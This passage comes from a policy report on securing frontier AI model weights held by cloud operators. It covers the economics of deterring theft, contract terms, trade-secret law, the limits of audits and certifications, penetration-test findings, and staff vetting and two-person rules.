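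A cap also gives the operator less reason to be careful. Suppose the cap is $1 billion and a new safeguard would reduce the yearly chance of a theft by one percentage point. The safeguard would save the operator $10 million a year in expected damages, so the contract gives the operator no reason to spend more than that. If the theft would cost the developer $50 billion, the safeguard is worth $500 million a year to the developer. Paying for the safeguard may be cheaper for the developer than arguing about the cap.

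### Why developers take bare metal

*Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that frontier developers rent bare metal, insist on treating every user and machine as untrusted, and generally leave the neocloud with read-only access to its own systems. Nanos and colleagues found some reasons for this caution when they tested 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026. On one cluster, a single key belonging to the provider gave full administrator rights on every machine. At another provider, one access token allowed its holder to read monitoring data from every customer, including banks and a national intelligence agency.

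These were ordinary commercial clusters. A developer that rents a whole building has fewer other tenants to worry about, but the provider's master key would be just as dangerous there. On bare metal, the developer can install its own operating system and control the passwords, so the operator doesn't need to hold a master key.

Read-only access stops the operator from changing settings or installing software, but anyone who can read the weights can copy them. Protecting the weights therefore depends on what the operator can read. CoreWeave may collect only operating statistics on the service it provides to OpenAI, such as uptime, error rates and security events, and only if they don't reveal OpenAI's data.

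Wiping a server does not remove everything an earlier user may have left on it. Some network cards are small computers with their own processor, memory and operating system, and Nanos and colleagues point out that tampering with the card's software survives when the server is reinstalled. A careful developer would require the operator by contract to reinstall the cards' software too before handing over the machines.

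Bare metal also moves responsibility to the developer. OpenAI alone is responsible for securing its environment and data, except to the extent that CoreWeave or a subcontractor causes a security incident by breaching the security standards. To hold CoreWeave responsible for a theft, OpenAI would have to show that such a breach caused it, and CoreWeave would have much of the evidence.

### When a theft pays

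Whether penalties deter a theft depends on a simple comparison. The theft pays if

*G* > *p* × *L*

where *G* is the thief's expected gain, *p* is the chance of getting caught, and *L* is everything the thief loses if caught, including damages, fines and customers.

In the 2025 dispute over Anthropic's commitments, Habryka suggested numbers for a cloud company that also builds models. Suppose 30 percent of the company's value depends on having the best model, and stealing a competitor's weights would raise its chance of having the best model by 10 percentage points. The expected gain is 0.30 × 0.10, or 3 percent of the company's value. If the chance of getting caught is 10 percent, getting caught must cost the company more than 0.03 / 0.10, or 30 percent of its value, to deter the theft. For a company worth $3 trillion, the expected gain is $90 billion and the loss needed to deter it is $900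 billion.

The result depends heavily on the chance of getting caught:

| Chance of getting caught | Loss needed to deter the theft, as a share of the company's value |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 3% | 100% |
| 1% | 300% |

Below 3 percent, even the loss of the whole company would not be enough.

Habryka did not think a theft was a good bet at the time, though he thought it could become one within months. He guessed there was a 50 percent chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft had a team capable of it, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk in the following year.

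In an earlier Twitter exchange with Habryka, the entrepreneur Max Hodak said there was about zero chance that Microsoft has a team for spying on its own US customers. He argued that Microsoft would lose much more from getting caught than it could gain, because the theft would be a felony that sent executives to prison and permanently damaged the company. Habryka answered that executives do sometimes commit felonies under pressure, as in Volkswagen's emissions fraud, where he thought the company had much less to gain. He also thought a company that got caught could probably pin the blame on someone. Karnofsky doubted that such a theft would happen, but only for the period before AI becomes far more capable.

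Hodak is probably right about the penalty a large cloud company would face for theft. Its business is looking after other companies' data, so stealing from one customer would give all the others a reason to leave. A 30 percent loss in its value is believable. His case is weaker on the chance of getting caught, because executives who order a theft can also alter the access logs. But they would need help from several people, any of whom might report them.

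The gain also depends on which model the company steals. Competitors can already buy answers from a released model and study them, so its weights are worth less to them than the weights of a model they cannot access. The unreleased model in a joint run is therefore a better target than the older models its developer already sells.

A technician who steals a model alone stands to gain whatever a buyer will pay, but risks losing a job and perhaps spending years in prison. The technician hasn't signed the contract between the two companies. Thiergart and colleagues would have each person with access sign a separate agreement and renew it at least once a year. At the lowest levels, people sign a nondisclosure agreement. Higher levels add duties to report foreign contacts and limits on second jobs, and the highest restricts where people may work after they leave. A technician could never repay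 the value of a stolen frontier model, so these agreements deter mostly by making clear what is forbidden and what the person stands to lose.

### Operators that cannot pay

Damages do little to deter a company that can't pay them. Suppose that one of the five operators is worth $2 billion after its debts and that a buyer offers it $300 million for the weights. If the chance of getting caught is 10 percent, the owners' expected loss is at most $200 million, so the theft is profitable whether the contract sets damages at $2 billion or $200 billion. The larger figure may also be unenforceable. New York law governs both CoreWeave contracts, and New York courts won't enforce an agreed sum that is plainly out of proportion to the probable loss.

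Debt can make an operator more careful or more reckless. CoreWeave needs lenders to provide its service to OpenAI, and it can disclose their agreement to those lenders. An operator whose loans depend on one customer's payments could collapse if that customer left, so it may fear losing the contract more than it fears a lawsuit. But an operator that is already about to collapse has little left to lose. OpenAI can end its contract if CoreWeave enters bankruptcy, but by then the weights may have been on CoreWeave's machines for months.

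A developer can increase what an operator's owners stand to lose by asking for a guarantee from a richer parent company or a large deposit held by a bank. Insurance is less useful for deterrence. It may compensate the developer when an operator has been careless, but insurers normally refuse to cover a policyholder's deliberate theft.

### Operators that compete with the developer

A neocloud that steals weights has to find a buyer, which is risky. A competitor can use stolen weights in its own research without telling anyone outside the company, so it has more to gain and may be less likely to get caught.

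Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes SpaceX's prospectus on its agreements with Anthropic, which gave Anthropic capacity at both Colossus and Colossus II. In May 2026, SpaceX was also training its own Grok 5 model at Colossus II, so SpaceX staff may be looking after both companies' models there.

SpaceX also has a lot of money at stake. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives that total for payments through May 2029. But either company can end the deal on 90 days' notice, so SpaceX can count on only about three months of payments, or $3.75 billion at the full rate. The short notice period lets Anthropic leave soon after a breach, but it weakens deterrence if SpaceX comes to expect Anthropic to leave anyway.

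Meta can leave its contract if a direct competitor buys CoreWeave, which covers the case where an operator becomes a competitor after signing. That right would not have helped Anthropic, which knew SpaceX was a competitor when it signed. A developer in that position can ask for separate buildings and staff, and for a rule that nobody who works on the operator's own models may administer the machines the developer rents. Such a rule won't stop senior managers who are determined to steal, but it forces them to involve people who have no other reason to be near the weights, which makes the theft harder to explain if anyone notices.

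### What trade-secret law adds

In the United States, information such as model weights is a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't have it and its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. This is one reason to write detailed contracts, which can help a developer even against a thief who never signed one. If the developer gave its weights to five operators without confidentiality terms or limits on access, the thief could argue that the weights were no longer a trade secret.

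The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a stolen trade secret sue in federal court. A judge can order the thief to stop using the secret and, in extraordinary cases, have officers seize copies before the thief learns of the lawsuit. The owner can recover its own losses and any additional gains the thief made. If the theft was willful and malicious, the court can award additional damages of up to twice that amount.

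Theft of trade secrets is also a crime under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. An individual faces up to 10 years in prison, or 15 if the theft was meant to benefit a foreign government. For a commercial theft, a court can fine a company up to the greater of $5 million or three times the secret's value to that company.

These limits allow a rough check on Habryka's example. Suppose a court values both the damages and the stolen secret at the thief's expected gain, 3 percent of the company's value. The damages and the fine could then each reach three times that gain, for a total of 18 percent of the company's value, well short of the 30 percent needed. On these assumptions, the maximum financial penalties would be enough only if the chance of getting caught were above one in six. The damages could be higher if the developer lost more than the thief gained. Otherwise, lost customers and the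 threat of prison have to make up the difference.

All of this assumes that the developer can find the thief and bring the case before a court that will enforce the law, which is much harder when the thief is abroad.

### Copies and know-how

A court can order a company to delete stolen model weights, but nobody can prove that no other copy exists. If someone posts the weights online, the developer may still win damages from the thief, but damages cannot make the weights secret again.

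The thief can also start using the weights at once, while a lawsuit takes years. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace continued through a two-year lawsuit, competitors could match the stolen model by the end of the case with an eighth of the computing power originally needed. The thief would have had the model while it was most valuable, before the court ruled.

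Know-how is even harder to recover. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some of the most valuable methods in AI are simple enough to leak in a casual conversation. A company can apply a stolen method to several later generations of its own models if it has the computing power, data and engineers. A thief can also learn some of the methods behind a model from its weights, and may keep that knowledge after deleting the weights on a judge's orders.

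The developer would also struggle to prove that a competitor had used its methods. Both CoreWeave contracts exclude from confidentiality anything the other company develops independently, and trade-secret law also allows independent discovery. An operator whose engineers saw the training code could claim to have developed the same method independently. A judge also cannot use the Defend Trade Secrets Act to stop an engineer from joining a competitor merely because of what the engineer knows.

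### Duties and the right to inspect

Contracts are most useful before anything goes wrong. They specify who must update the software, approve a repair crew, keep the logs and call the developer at night. They also give the developer rights it would not otherwise have at the operators' sites. For the five-operator run, the most valuable rights would be to inspect each site without warning and to receive copies of the access logs in real time.

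Operators fix problems when their customers know about them. When providers ignored or argued with Nanos and colleagues, the researchers told the providers' customers and investors. In every case, the researchers either received written confirmation of a fix or checked it themselves. But one provider's marketing team twice asked them to remove or rephrase a published finding because it might hurt the brand. An operator with that concern has a reason to keep quiet about a weakness only it knows of, so the developer needs the right to inspect for itself.

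## What audits and certificates can show

An operator that wants to join a consortium will probably offer certificates as evidence of its security, most likely SOC 2, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP. SOC 2 is an accounting firm's report on a company's controls, or safeguards, such as locked doors and password rules. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and FedRAMP is the US government's program for approving cloud services for its own agencies.

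| | SOC 2 | ISO 27001 | FedRAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides which systems count | The company | The company | The company, subject to government review |
| Who chooses the controls | The company, to meet the accounting profession's general criteria | The company, based on its own risk assessment | The government, according to how sensitive the data is |
| Who tests them | A licensed accounting firm | An accredited certification body | Usually an accredited assessor |
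| Period | One date (Type 1) or several months to a year (Type 2) | Three years, with yearly check-ups | Yearly tests, with regular scans in between |

Companies usually share SOC 2 reports only in confidence, but METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has published its own. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* (2025) shows how much the client decides. METR described the system, selected the criteria and listed the controls. It included its main evaluation platform and left out its developers' test environments. The auditors then judged whether the controls were suitably designed on a single date, August 1, 2025, and signed their opinion in mid-December. They assumed, without testing, that METR's controls worked as designed on that date and that Amazon, which hosts the platform, applied its own controls.

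For a Type 2 report, auditors also test whether the controls worked over a period, usually by checking a sample. They might pick 25 of the year's new employees and look for a background check on each. But a Type 2 report can have the same gap where another company is responsible for the controls. Amazon is responsible for the physical security of METR's servers, and METR relies on a yearly review of Amazon's audit reports. An operator that rents its building can rely on its landlord's reports in the same way. The operator could then get a clean report from auditors who never checked the guards or who has keys to the machine rooms, so a developer should ask for the landlord's report too.

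The reports also arrive late. Google Cloud publishes SOC 3 reports, which are public summaries of this kind of audit. The report for the year starting February 1 comes out in late April of the following year, almost 15 months after the period began. A training run could start and finish before any auditor reports on it.

FedRAMP leaves the company the least freedom, because the government sets the controls and scans continue after approval. But it covers a particular cloud service for federal agencies, which may not include a building full of bare-metal machines that an operator rents to one developer.

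Certificates are more useful for ruling out careless operators than for identifying safe ones. SemiAnalysis, which rates AI cloud companies, counts a missing SOC 2 or ISO 27001 as a basic failing. Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis* mentions providers in the bottom group that had neither.

### Reports without real testing

A developer that relies on a certificate also relies on the auditor having done the work. In March 2026, an anonymous group of former customers accused Delve, a startup that sells compliance software, of supplying fake audits. The group, called DeepDelver, alleged in *Delve* that the startup fabricated evidence and depended on auditors who approved reports without proper checks. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the group examined 494 SOC 2 reports and found 493 of them nearly identical, down to the grammatical errors. Shnider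 (2026), an executive at the assessment firm Coalfire, describes further allegations, including minutes of board meetings that never took place and auditors' conclusions written before clients had described their companies.

According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), Delve disputed this, saying that customers can choose their own auditors and that the firms in its network are widely used.

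The similar wording is weak evidence by itself, since audit reports contain a lot of standard text. The absence of security incidents in all 259 Type 2 reports is less suspicious than it sounds, because auditors expect companies to disclose only significant incidents and many of the clients were small startups. Cyber Matters, however, finds it almost impossible that all of the reports are truthful on this point. Conclusions written before the tests would be much stronger evidence against the reports. IANS advises Delve's customers to treat any control as unproven if the auditor's conclusion came before testing was finished.

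A consortium can avoid part of this problem by having the developer choose and pay one auditor for all five operators. The auditor then has no reason to please the companies it examines. But it would learn the weaknesses of every site that holds the weights, which would make it a target for attackers.

### Defense contractors and CMMC

For years, the US Defense Department let contractors vouch for their own compliance with its security rules. From the end of 2017, those that handled sensitive but unclassified information had to meet 110 security requirements from NIST, the US standards agency. In 2019 the department's inspector general reported that contractors were not applying the requirements consistently, and that some fell short on basics such as strong passwords and multi-factor authentication. By then, hackers had stolen defense secrets from subcontractors.

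The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which outside assessors would check many of the companies. It announced the program in 2019 but began writing it into contracts only in November 2025, starting with self-assessments. Alspach (2026) reported in *CMMC* that outside assessments were to become mandatory for many contractors on November 10, 2026.

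The department had far too few assessors. It had estimated that about 77,000 companies would need an outside assessment, but only around 100 assessment firms existed in May 2026 (Host 2026, *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*). Since certificates last three years, each firm would have had to complete more than 250 assessments a year.

In July 2026 the department suspended the requirement and began a 60-day review (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*). Contractors must still meet the underlying security requirements. *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (SC Media, 2026) reports that the department received more than 1,100 responses, that over half supported the pause, and that the main complaint was the cost to smaller companies. For now, the department is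 using self-assessments and government-led evaluations. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wants the program to rely less on checks at a single point in time. In late October the department's task force outlined some short- and medium-term reforms (Federal News Network, 2026, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*).

Self-assessment does not seem to have become more reliable. Two industry surveys covered by Kovacs (2026), in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, found that contractors were growing more confident of their compliance while their ability to demonstrate it lagged. However, in a third survey, covered in MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*, most respondents either had the main certificate or were still working toward it. Companies that sell compliance products or services ran all three surveys.

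The precedent supports outside checks, and a consortium of five operators would avoid the shortage of assessors that stalled CMMC. One developer with a large budget can have five operators examined without waiting for a national supply of assessors. Cost could still be a problem further down the supply chain, where electricians and network repair crews may work for firms as small as those that complained to the department.

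### From questionnaires to break-in attempts

People use the word "audit" for checks that differ greatly in what they can find. Suppose an operator's staff hold a master key to every machine.

In a paper review, the auditor reads policies and answers to questionnaires. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, publishes a list of yes/no questions for this purpose. The operator might truthfully answer that it has a policy on master keys. A configuration check of the machines' actual settings would reveal that they accept a master key. In a penetration test, hired experts try to break in and might find the key on a poorly protected server and use it to reach the weights. Continuous monitoring could raise an alarm when someone uses the key at an unusual hour, but this helps only if the alarm reaches someone who wants to know about it.

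The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) offers some guidance for auditors who want to go beyond questionnaires when assessing AI clouds. It covers isolation between customers, logging, identity controls and suppliers.

### What SemiAnalysis found on 32 clusters

The best public evidence on the security of neoclouds comes from SemiAnalysis's 2026 tests, in which Nanos and colleagues combined configuration checks with penetration tests on 32 clusters from 25 providers. They used a program that compares the software on a cluster with the oldest versions that have no known weaknesses. They also tried to get past the barriers between customers and interviewed providers and their clients about how the systems were built. They needed only weaknesses that were already public, some of them for more than three years.

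Slow updating was a common problem. Only a handful of the providers tracked security bulletins automatically, and most of the others updated on a fixed cycle of a month or longer. One weakness in Nvidia's software, publicly known since 2025, lets a program escape from its container, a software wrapper that separates it from other programs on the machine. The escape still worked at several providers. After escaping, the team was still inside a virtual machine, a stronger barrier that it did not try to break out of.

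Network isolation failed in several ways. On one cluster, the team could list 532 machines and other endpoints, with names that revealed other customers. On another, it could find 80 machines but could not get its own four to communicate with each other properly. That provider had also left out a security key, which it blamed on rushing to prepare the machines for the test.

In the most serious case, customers shared machines that the provider should have kept separate. The software was more than two years out of date, and a control service on each machine was reachable from the internet. In an afternoon, the team built an attack that let one customer run programs on another customer's system. It demonstrated the attack on a second account that the provider had set up for the purpose. The provider took months to fix everything. The real customers on the same infrastructure included a well-known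 company that sells access to open AI models.

The tests exposed information belonging to banks, telecom companies, universities, AI labs and the national intelligence agency of a country with one of the ten largest economies. The agency's information was exposed through the overly powerful access token mentioned earlier, which revealed details such as project names and how heavily the chips were used, but not customers' files. The provider fixed the flaw within a week.

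Results varied even within one company, with Microsoft's Azure cloud doing much better in one tested environment than in another. A test of one product therefore gives a developer little information about the building it will rent from the same operator.

These tests have important limits as evidence about a consortium:

- Nanos and colleagues do not name most of the providers that failed or count how many failed each test, so nobody can calculate a failure rate or avoid the worst companies.
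- The providers knew who would be using the clusters. Ordinary customers may get worse ones.
- The team tested what a customer can do to other customers. An operator's technician starts with much of the access that the team had to work for.
- Frontier developers usually rent bare metal, often with no other customers nearby to isolate.

Slow updating and rushed installation would matter in a dedicated building too. Physical security is harder to judge from this work. SemiAnalysis's full ratings, by Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026), in *ClusterMAX 3.0*, covered 77 providers, only 19 of which earned medals, but they rank managed clusters and do not directly test how well anyone runs a data center. Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, gave his impression as a customer in November 2026, writing that some leading neoclouds "lack basic understanding" of customer isolation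 or physical security, according to Prior (2026), in *Databricks Founder Exposes Security Weaknesses At Major Neoclouds*.

### Four levels of assurance

None of these checks is designed for a company that is trying to deceive the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that differ mainly in how much the auditor has to trust what the company says. The levels are meant for audits of AI developers, but most of the reasoning also applies to operators.

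| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Negligence, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas they examine | Problems elsewhere, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, or collusion among several parties |
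| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Completely new methods of evasion |

An ordinary SOC 2 report is closest to the bottom of this scale. AAL-2 would be a big improvement for a consortium because the auditors would interview staff and rely mainly on direct evidence. It would also be cheap, since five AAL-2 audits at $1 million each would cost about as much as Anthropic pays to rent Colossus 1 for three hours.

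But a developer that fears an operator's management needs at least AAL-3, which Brundage and colleagues considered very difficult in January 2026 and possible by early 2027 only if companies soon invested heavily. Even AAL-3 can miss abuses where the operator has the most control, because the operator's own staff maintain the monitoring equipment. AAL-4 is meant to detect such abuses through unannounced inspections, tamper-evident logs, several independent audit teams and destructive tests on samples of the hardware. It also uses signed proofs from the hardware, which the machines in the five-operator example can't provide. Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-4 infeasible at the time and hoped it would become feasible in late 2027 at the earliest.

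### Thefts that leave no trace

Copying the weights leaves the original unchanged and does not interrupt the training run, so the only evidence may be a log entry or a few minutes of video. An audit can show that the operator keeps logs, limits access and has cameras, but it can't show that nobody copied the weights if the people who could have copied them also control the logs.

An auditor who checks only a sample of records can miss violations. Suppose a site has 1,000 access records for the year and five are improper. An auditor who checks 25 at random has an 88 percent chance of missing all five. Checking all 1,000 would find them, but if someone at the operator has deleted the five records, a check of the remaining 995 finds nothing wrong.

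Promises to delete data are just as hard to check, because a developer can watch an operator wipe a disk but can't inspect disks it doesn't know about. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, mention that several AI providers were breaking their promises of zero data retention, and that OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, removed 125 services sold on those terms. OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave also has a zero-retention policy.

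A clean audit is good evidence against carelessness but only weak evidence against theft by management. How strongly it counts against theft by a technician acting alone depends on whether that technician can alter the records.

### Logs, visits and resident inspectors

The cheapest improvement is to send every log entry to the developer's own machines immediately. Each entry can include a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so that changing or removing an old entry creates a detectable mismatch. An insider then has to tamper with an entry before it is sent. This defeats later cover-ups but does nothing about events that never enter the log, such as someone connecting a disk while the logging software is off.

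To help find missing entries, the developer can compare door records, camera footage, repair tickets and the status data from its own training software. If a machine goes offline for 40 minutes and there is no repair ticket, someone has to explain why. The comparison works best if different companies keep the records, for example with the landlord running the doors and the developer running the cameras. It will also produce many false alarms, since equipment fails constantly during a large run.

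Unannounced visits are effective against thefts that need equipment to stay in place. If inspectors come on 12 random days a year, at least one visit has about a 63 percent chance of falling within the 30 days that a thief leaves a device on a rack, and a 21 percent chance if the device is there for only a week. A technician who copies 2 terabytes of weights to a disk at 1 gigabyte per second needs only about 33 minutes. The chance that inspectors come on that day is 3 percent, and they would still have to be looking in the right place. An operator that can't predict the visits also has to follow its own rules every day.

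Resident inspectors are on site all the time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations them at every operating nuclear power plant. A developer could put its own employees, or an independent auditor's, in each operator's building, with the right to enter any room and to be present whenever someone opens a machine that holds the weights. Covering one post around the clock takes about five people, so the five-operator run would need at least 25. A frontier developer could afford that, but one person can't watch every rack in a large data center, so inspectors would have to concentrate on repairs and on anything that leaves the building, including disks.

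Inspectors on the floor are also much less useful against an administrator who copies the weights over the network from an office. Catching that depends on the logs and on limits to outgoing traffic, and may also depend on coworkers reporting it. Brundage et al. include rewards for whistleblowers who report theft among the methods for AAL-4. A reward is most useful against a theft ordered by management, because anyone asked to help could claim it.

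Every inspector is another person with access to the buildings and some knowledge of their defenses, so the developer has to vet inspectors at least as carefully as the technicians they watch.

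## Vetting and monitoring the operators' staff

Vetting keeps some would-be thieves away from the machines, and monitoring can help an operator notice when an employee becomes a risk. These measures work mainly against a technician or administrator who acts alone, because the operator's own managers run them.

An employer starts by confirming applicants' identities. This matters most for remote administrators, since North Korean workers have used stolen identities to get remote jobs at many US companies. The employer then checks for criminal convictions, though many people who steal from their employers have none.

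For more sensitive jobs, applicants also fill in a disclosure form about their past addresses and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts and debts. Investigators compare the answers with other records, and a lie on the form may worry them more than the fact it was meant to hide. They may also interview the applicant and people who know them. After hiring, the employer repeats the checks every year or two (rescreening). Between rescreenings, it uses continuous monitoring, such as alerts about new arrests and reviews of activity on each account.

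### Five levels in the SL5 draft

The draft standard for SL5, RAND's top security level, contains the most detailed public plan for vetting people who work around model weights. Thiergart and colleagues assign every job one of five Sensitivity Levels (SenL-1 to SenL-5), according to how much access it gives to protected models and critical infrastructure. SenL-1 covers ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 covers the custodians of the weights.

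| Level | Checks before access | Monitoring | Duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form and basic checks | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | Nondisclosure agreement, consent to monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form and deeper checks | More intensive | Report foreign contacts, limit second jobs |
| SenL-4 | As above, plus interviews with the person and references | More intensive again | Give notice of travel, accept two-person approval |
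| SenL-5 | As for SenL-4 | Close monitoring of everything done on the most sensitive systems | Special rules for custodians, limits on later jobs |

Under the draft, everyone fills in a "Private SF-86". The original SF-86 is the US government's long questionnaire for people who need a security clearance. The private version covers similar information, but investigators may check it only against sources that a private company can lawfully use. The employer rescreens people every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, and also when they move to a more sensitive job or monitoring turns up something worrying.

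Only people with SenL-5 clearance may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including suppliers and SenL-4 staff, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit, and a log must record everything the visitor does. Two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian, must approve any operation on the weights.

The escort rule would take a lot of staff time during a large training run, because equipment fails so often. Suppose repair crews make 40 two-hour visits a day to one site. If every visit needs two SenL-5 staff and no visits overlap in the same room, escorting would take 160 staff hours, or 20 full shifts, every day. An operator could reduce this by grouping repairs or by clearing its most frequent visitors to SenL-5.

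### What a government clearance would add

Thiergart and colleagues describe their framework as the strongest version of government clearance that is feasible for private companies. They say it is an open question whether the framework is good enough against the intelligence services that SL5 is meant to stop. These services can choose a recruit with a clean record and honest references, or approach an employee who passed every check years ago.

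A government can compare an applicant's answers with intelligence files and other records that companies cannot see. Lying on the government's own SF-86 is also a federal crime, while an applicant who lies on a private form may only lose the job. These advantages help most against a spy whom the government already has some reason to suspect, and much less against an unknown recruit. A clearance also doesn't protect the weights if a government lawfully orders a loyal employee to copy them.

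An operator in the United States normally needs a government contract that involves classified work before its technicians can get security clearances. Thiergart and colleagues suggest pursuing such contracts, arranging for the government to share information, or asking for new legal powers. The government already vets some private-sector workers, and the *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024) from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, also apply to them.

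In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) argued that US clearance processes are too slow for the AI industry and that AI companies have many technical staff who are not US citizens and whom they cannot replace. Her figures were informal, and she was describing developers. An operator's technicians in Texas or West Virginia may be easier to clear, because fewer of them are likely to be non-citizens and they need less freedom to move between projects than researchers do.

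Even a government clearance reflects what investigators knew when they granted it. Open Casebook, a collection of legal teaching materials, calls this a "certification model", in which people are assessed at set times, and notes that the growing use of contractors has strained it.

### Why screening flags mostly honest people

Very few employees would steal a model, so even a fairly accurate test will flag far more honest people than thieves. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the polygraph, or lie detector, for the US Energy Department, which used it to screen staff at its nuclear weapons laboratories. To illustrate this problem, the council's committee of scientists imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test more accurate than it thought the polygraph was.

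| Setting of the test | Spies caught | Spies missed | Honest people flagged | Share of flagged people who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 1 in 201 |
| Strict | 2 | 8 | 39 | about 1 in 20 |

On the sensitive setting, the agency would have to investigate 1,606 people to find eight spies. On the strict setting, it would have to investigate only 41, but eight spies would keep their jobs. The example also assumes that no spy tries to beat the test, as Fienberg (2002) pointed out in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, a statement presenting the committee's findings.

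The share of flagged people who are spies follows from three numbers:

share = *b* × *h* / (*b* × *h* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Here *b* is the base rate, or the share of spies among everyone tested, *h* is the share of spies the test catches, and *f* is the share of honest people it flags. On the sensitive setting, *b* is 0.001, *h* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.16, so about half a percent of the people flagged are spies. For half of them to be spies, the test would have to catch the same eight spies while flagging only eight honest people instead of 1,598.

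Background checks can also flag far more honest employees than would-be thieves. Suppose 30 percent of would-be thieves have large debts, compared with 10 percent of honest employees. In a workforce of 10,000 with 10 would-be thieves, screening for large debts would flag three would-be thieves and 999 honest employees.

Screening still lowers the risk. In the committee's example, one employee in 1,000 is a spy, but only about one in 4,200 of those who pass the sensitive test is. An operator with plenty of applicants could reject everyone who fails without having to find out which of them were spies. That would be unfair to the 16 percent of honest applicants it turned away, and the actual benefit would be smaller because real polygraph tests are less accurate than the one in the example. The National Research Council recommended that any agency that uses the polygraph treat a failed test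 only as a reason to investigate further. It also thought that polygraph screening may deter some people from breaking the rules or applying for the job, as long as they believe it works.

The Energy Department later narrowed its polygraph program, cutting the number of employees subject to the test from an estimated 20,000 or more to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Most private operators can't test their staff this way, because a 1988 US law bars most private employers from using lie detectors.

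### Access limits and the two-person rule

An operator can reduce the risk without identifying dishonest staff, either by giving fewer people access to the weights or by requiring two people to be present whenever anyone could copy them. Suppose 200 people at one site could each copy the weights alone, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to do so. That figure comes from the polygraph example and is not an estimate for real data centers. The table shows the chance that the site employs enough willing people for a theft.

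| Measure | Chance of enough willing people | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | None |
| Screen everyone with the sensitive test and remove those who fail | 4% | About 32 honest people lose their access |
| Limit access to 20 people | 2% | Repairs wait for fewer people |
| Require two people for all access | 1.7% | More staff time |
| Limit access to 20 people and require two of them | 0.02% | Both of the above |

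In this example, limiting access or requiring two people reduces the risk more than the test does, and neither involves accusing anyone. Limiting access to 20 people and also applying a two-person rule lowers the chance to about 1 in 5,000.

The figures for the two-person rule assume that staff members' intentions are independent, which is often false. A state that places one recruit at a site may place another, and a thief may bribe or trick a colleague. But two willing thieves at the same site may never find out about each other or work the same shift. Thiergart and colleagues reproduce NIST guidance to consider rotating the people who approve sensitive operations. Rotation makes it harder for a pair to plan a theft.

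A two-person rule in the machine room doesn't cover an administrator who logs in alone from home, so the operator also needs software that blocks sensitive commands until a second person approves them. Dividing up access too finely slows work down. Thiergart thinks the extreme separation of information common in US government programs would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. This is less of a problem for operators, because their technicians need to know which part to replace but usually don't need to know anything about the model.

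### Microsoft's digital escorts

A second person is useful only if they understand what the first is doing. In 2025 the news organization ProPublica reported on how Microsoft maintained cloud systems for the US Defense Department. Anyone handling the department's sensitive data had to be a US citizen or permanent resident, but Microsoft relied on engineers around the world, including in China, so it hired "digital escorts", US staff with security clearances who took instructions from the foreign engineers. An engineer briefly described a job, such as updating a firewall, and the escort copied and pasted the engineer's commands into the government's system.

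ProPublica found that the escorts did not necessarily have the technical skill to spot a harmful command. The escorts had been vetted, but the people who decided what they typed had no clearance. The case shows a weakness in the arrangement, though nobody has publicly linked a theft to it.

ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used digital escorts for about a decade without Pentagon officials noticing. Microsoft said it had told the government about the practice, but a security plan that ProPublica obtained did not mention foreign engineers or the company's operations in China. In July 2025, after ProPublica's first article, Microsoft announced it would stop using engineers in China for the Defense Department's cloud systems. ProPublica later reported that the Pentagon was investigating the program.

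The Defense Department is one of the world's largest and most security-conscious customers. An AI developer could easily miss a similar arrangement at one of five operators, especially if it asks only about the people who work in the building. The contract should therefore require each operator to list everyone who can give instructions to its administrators, along with each person's employer and country.

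### Insiders who passed the checks

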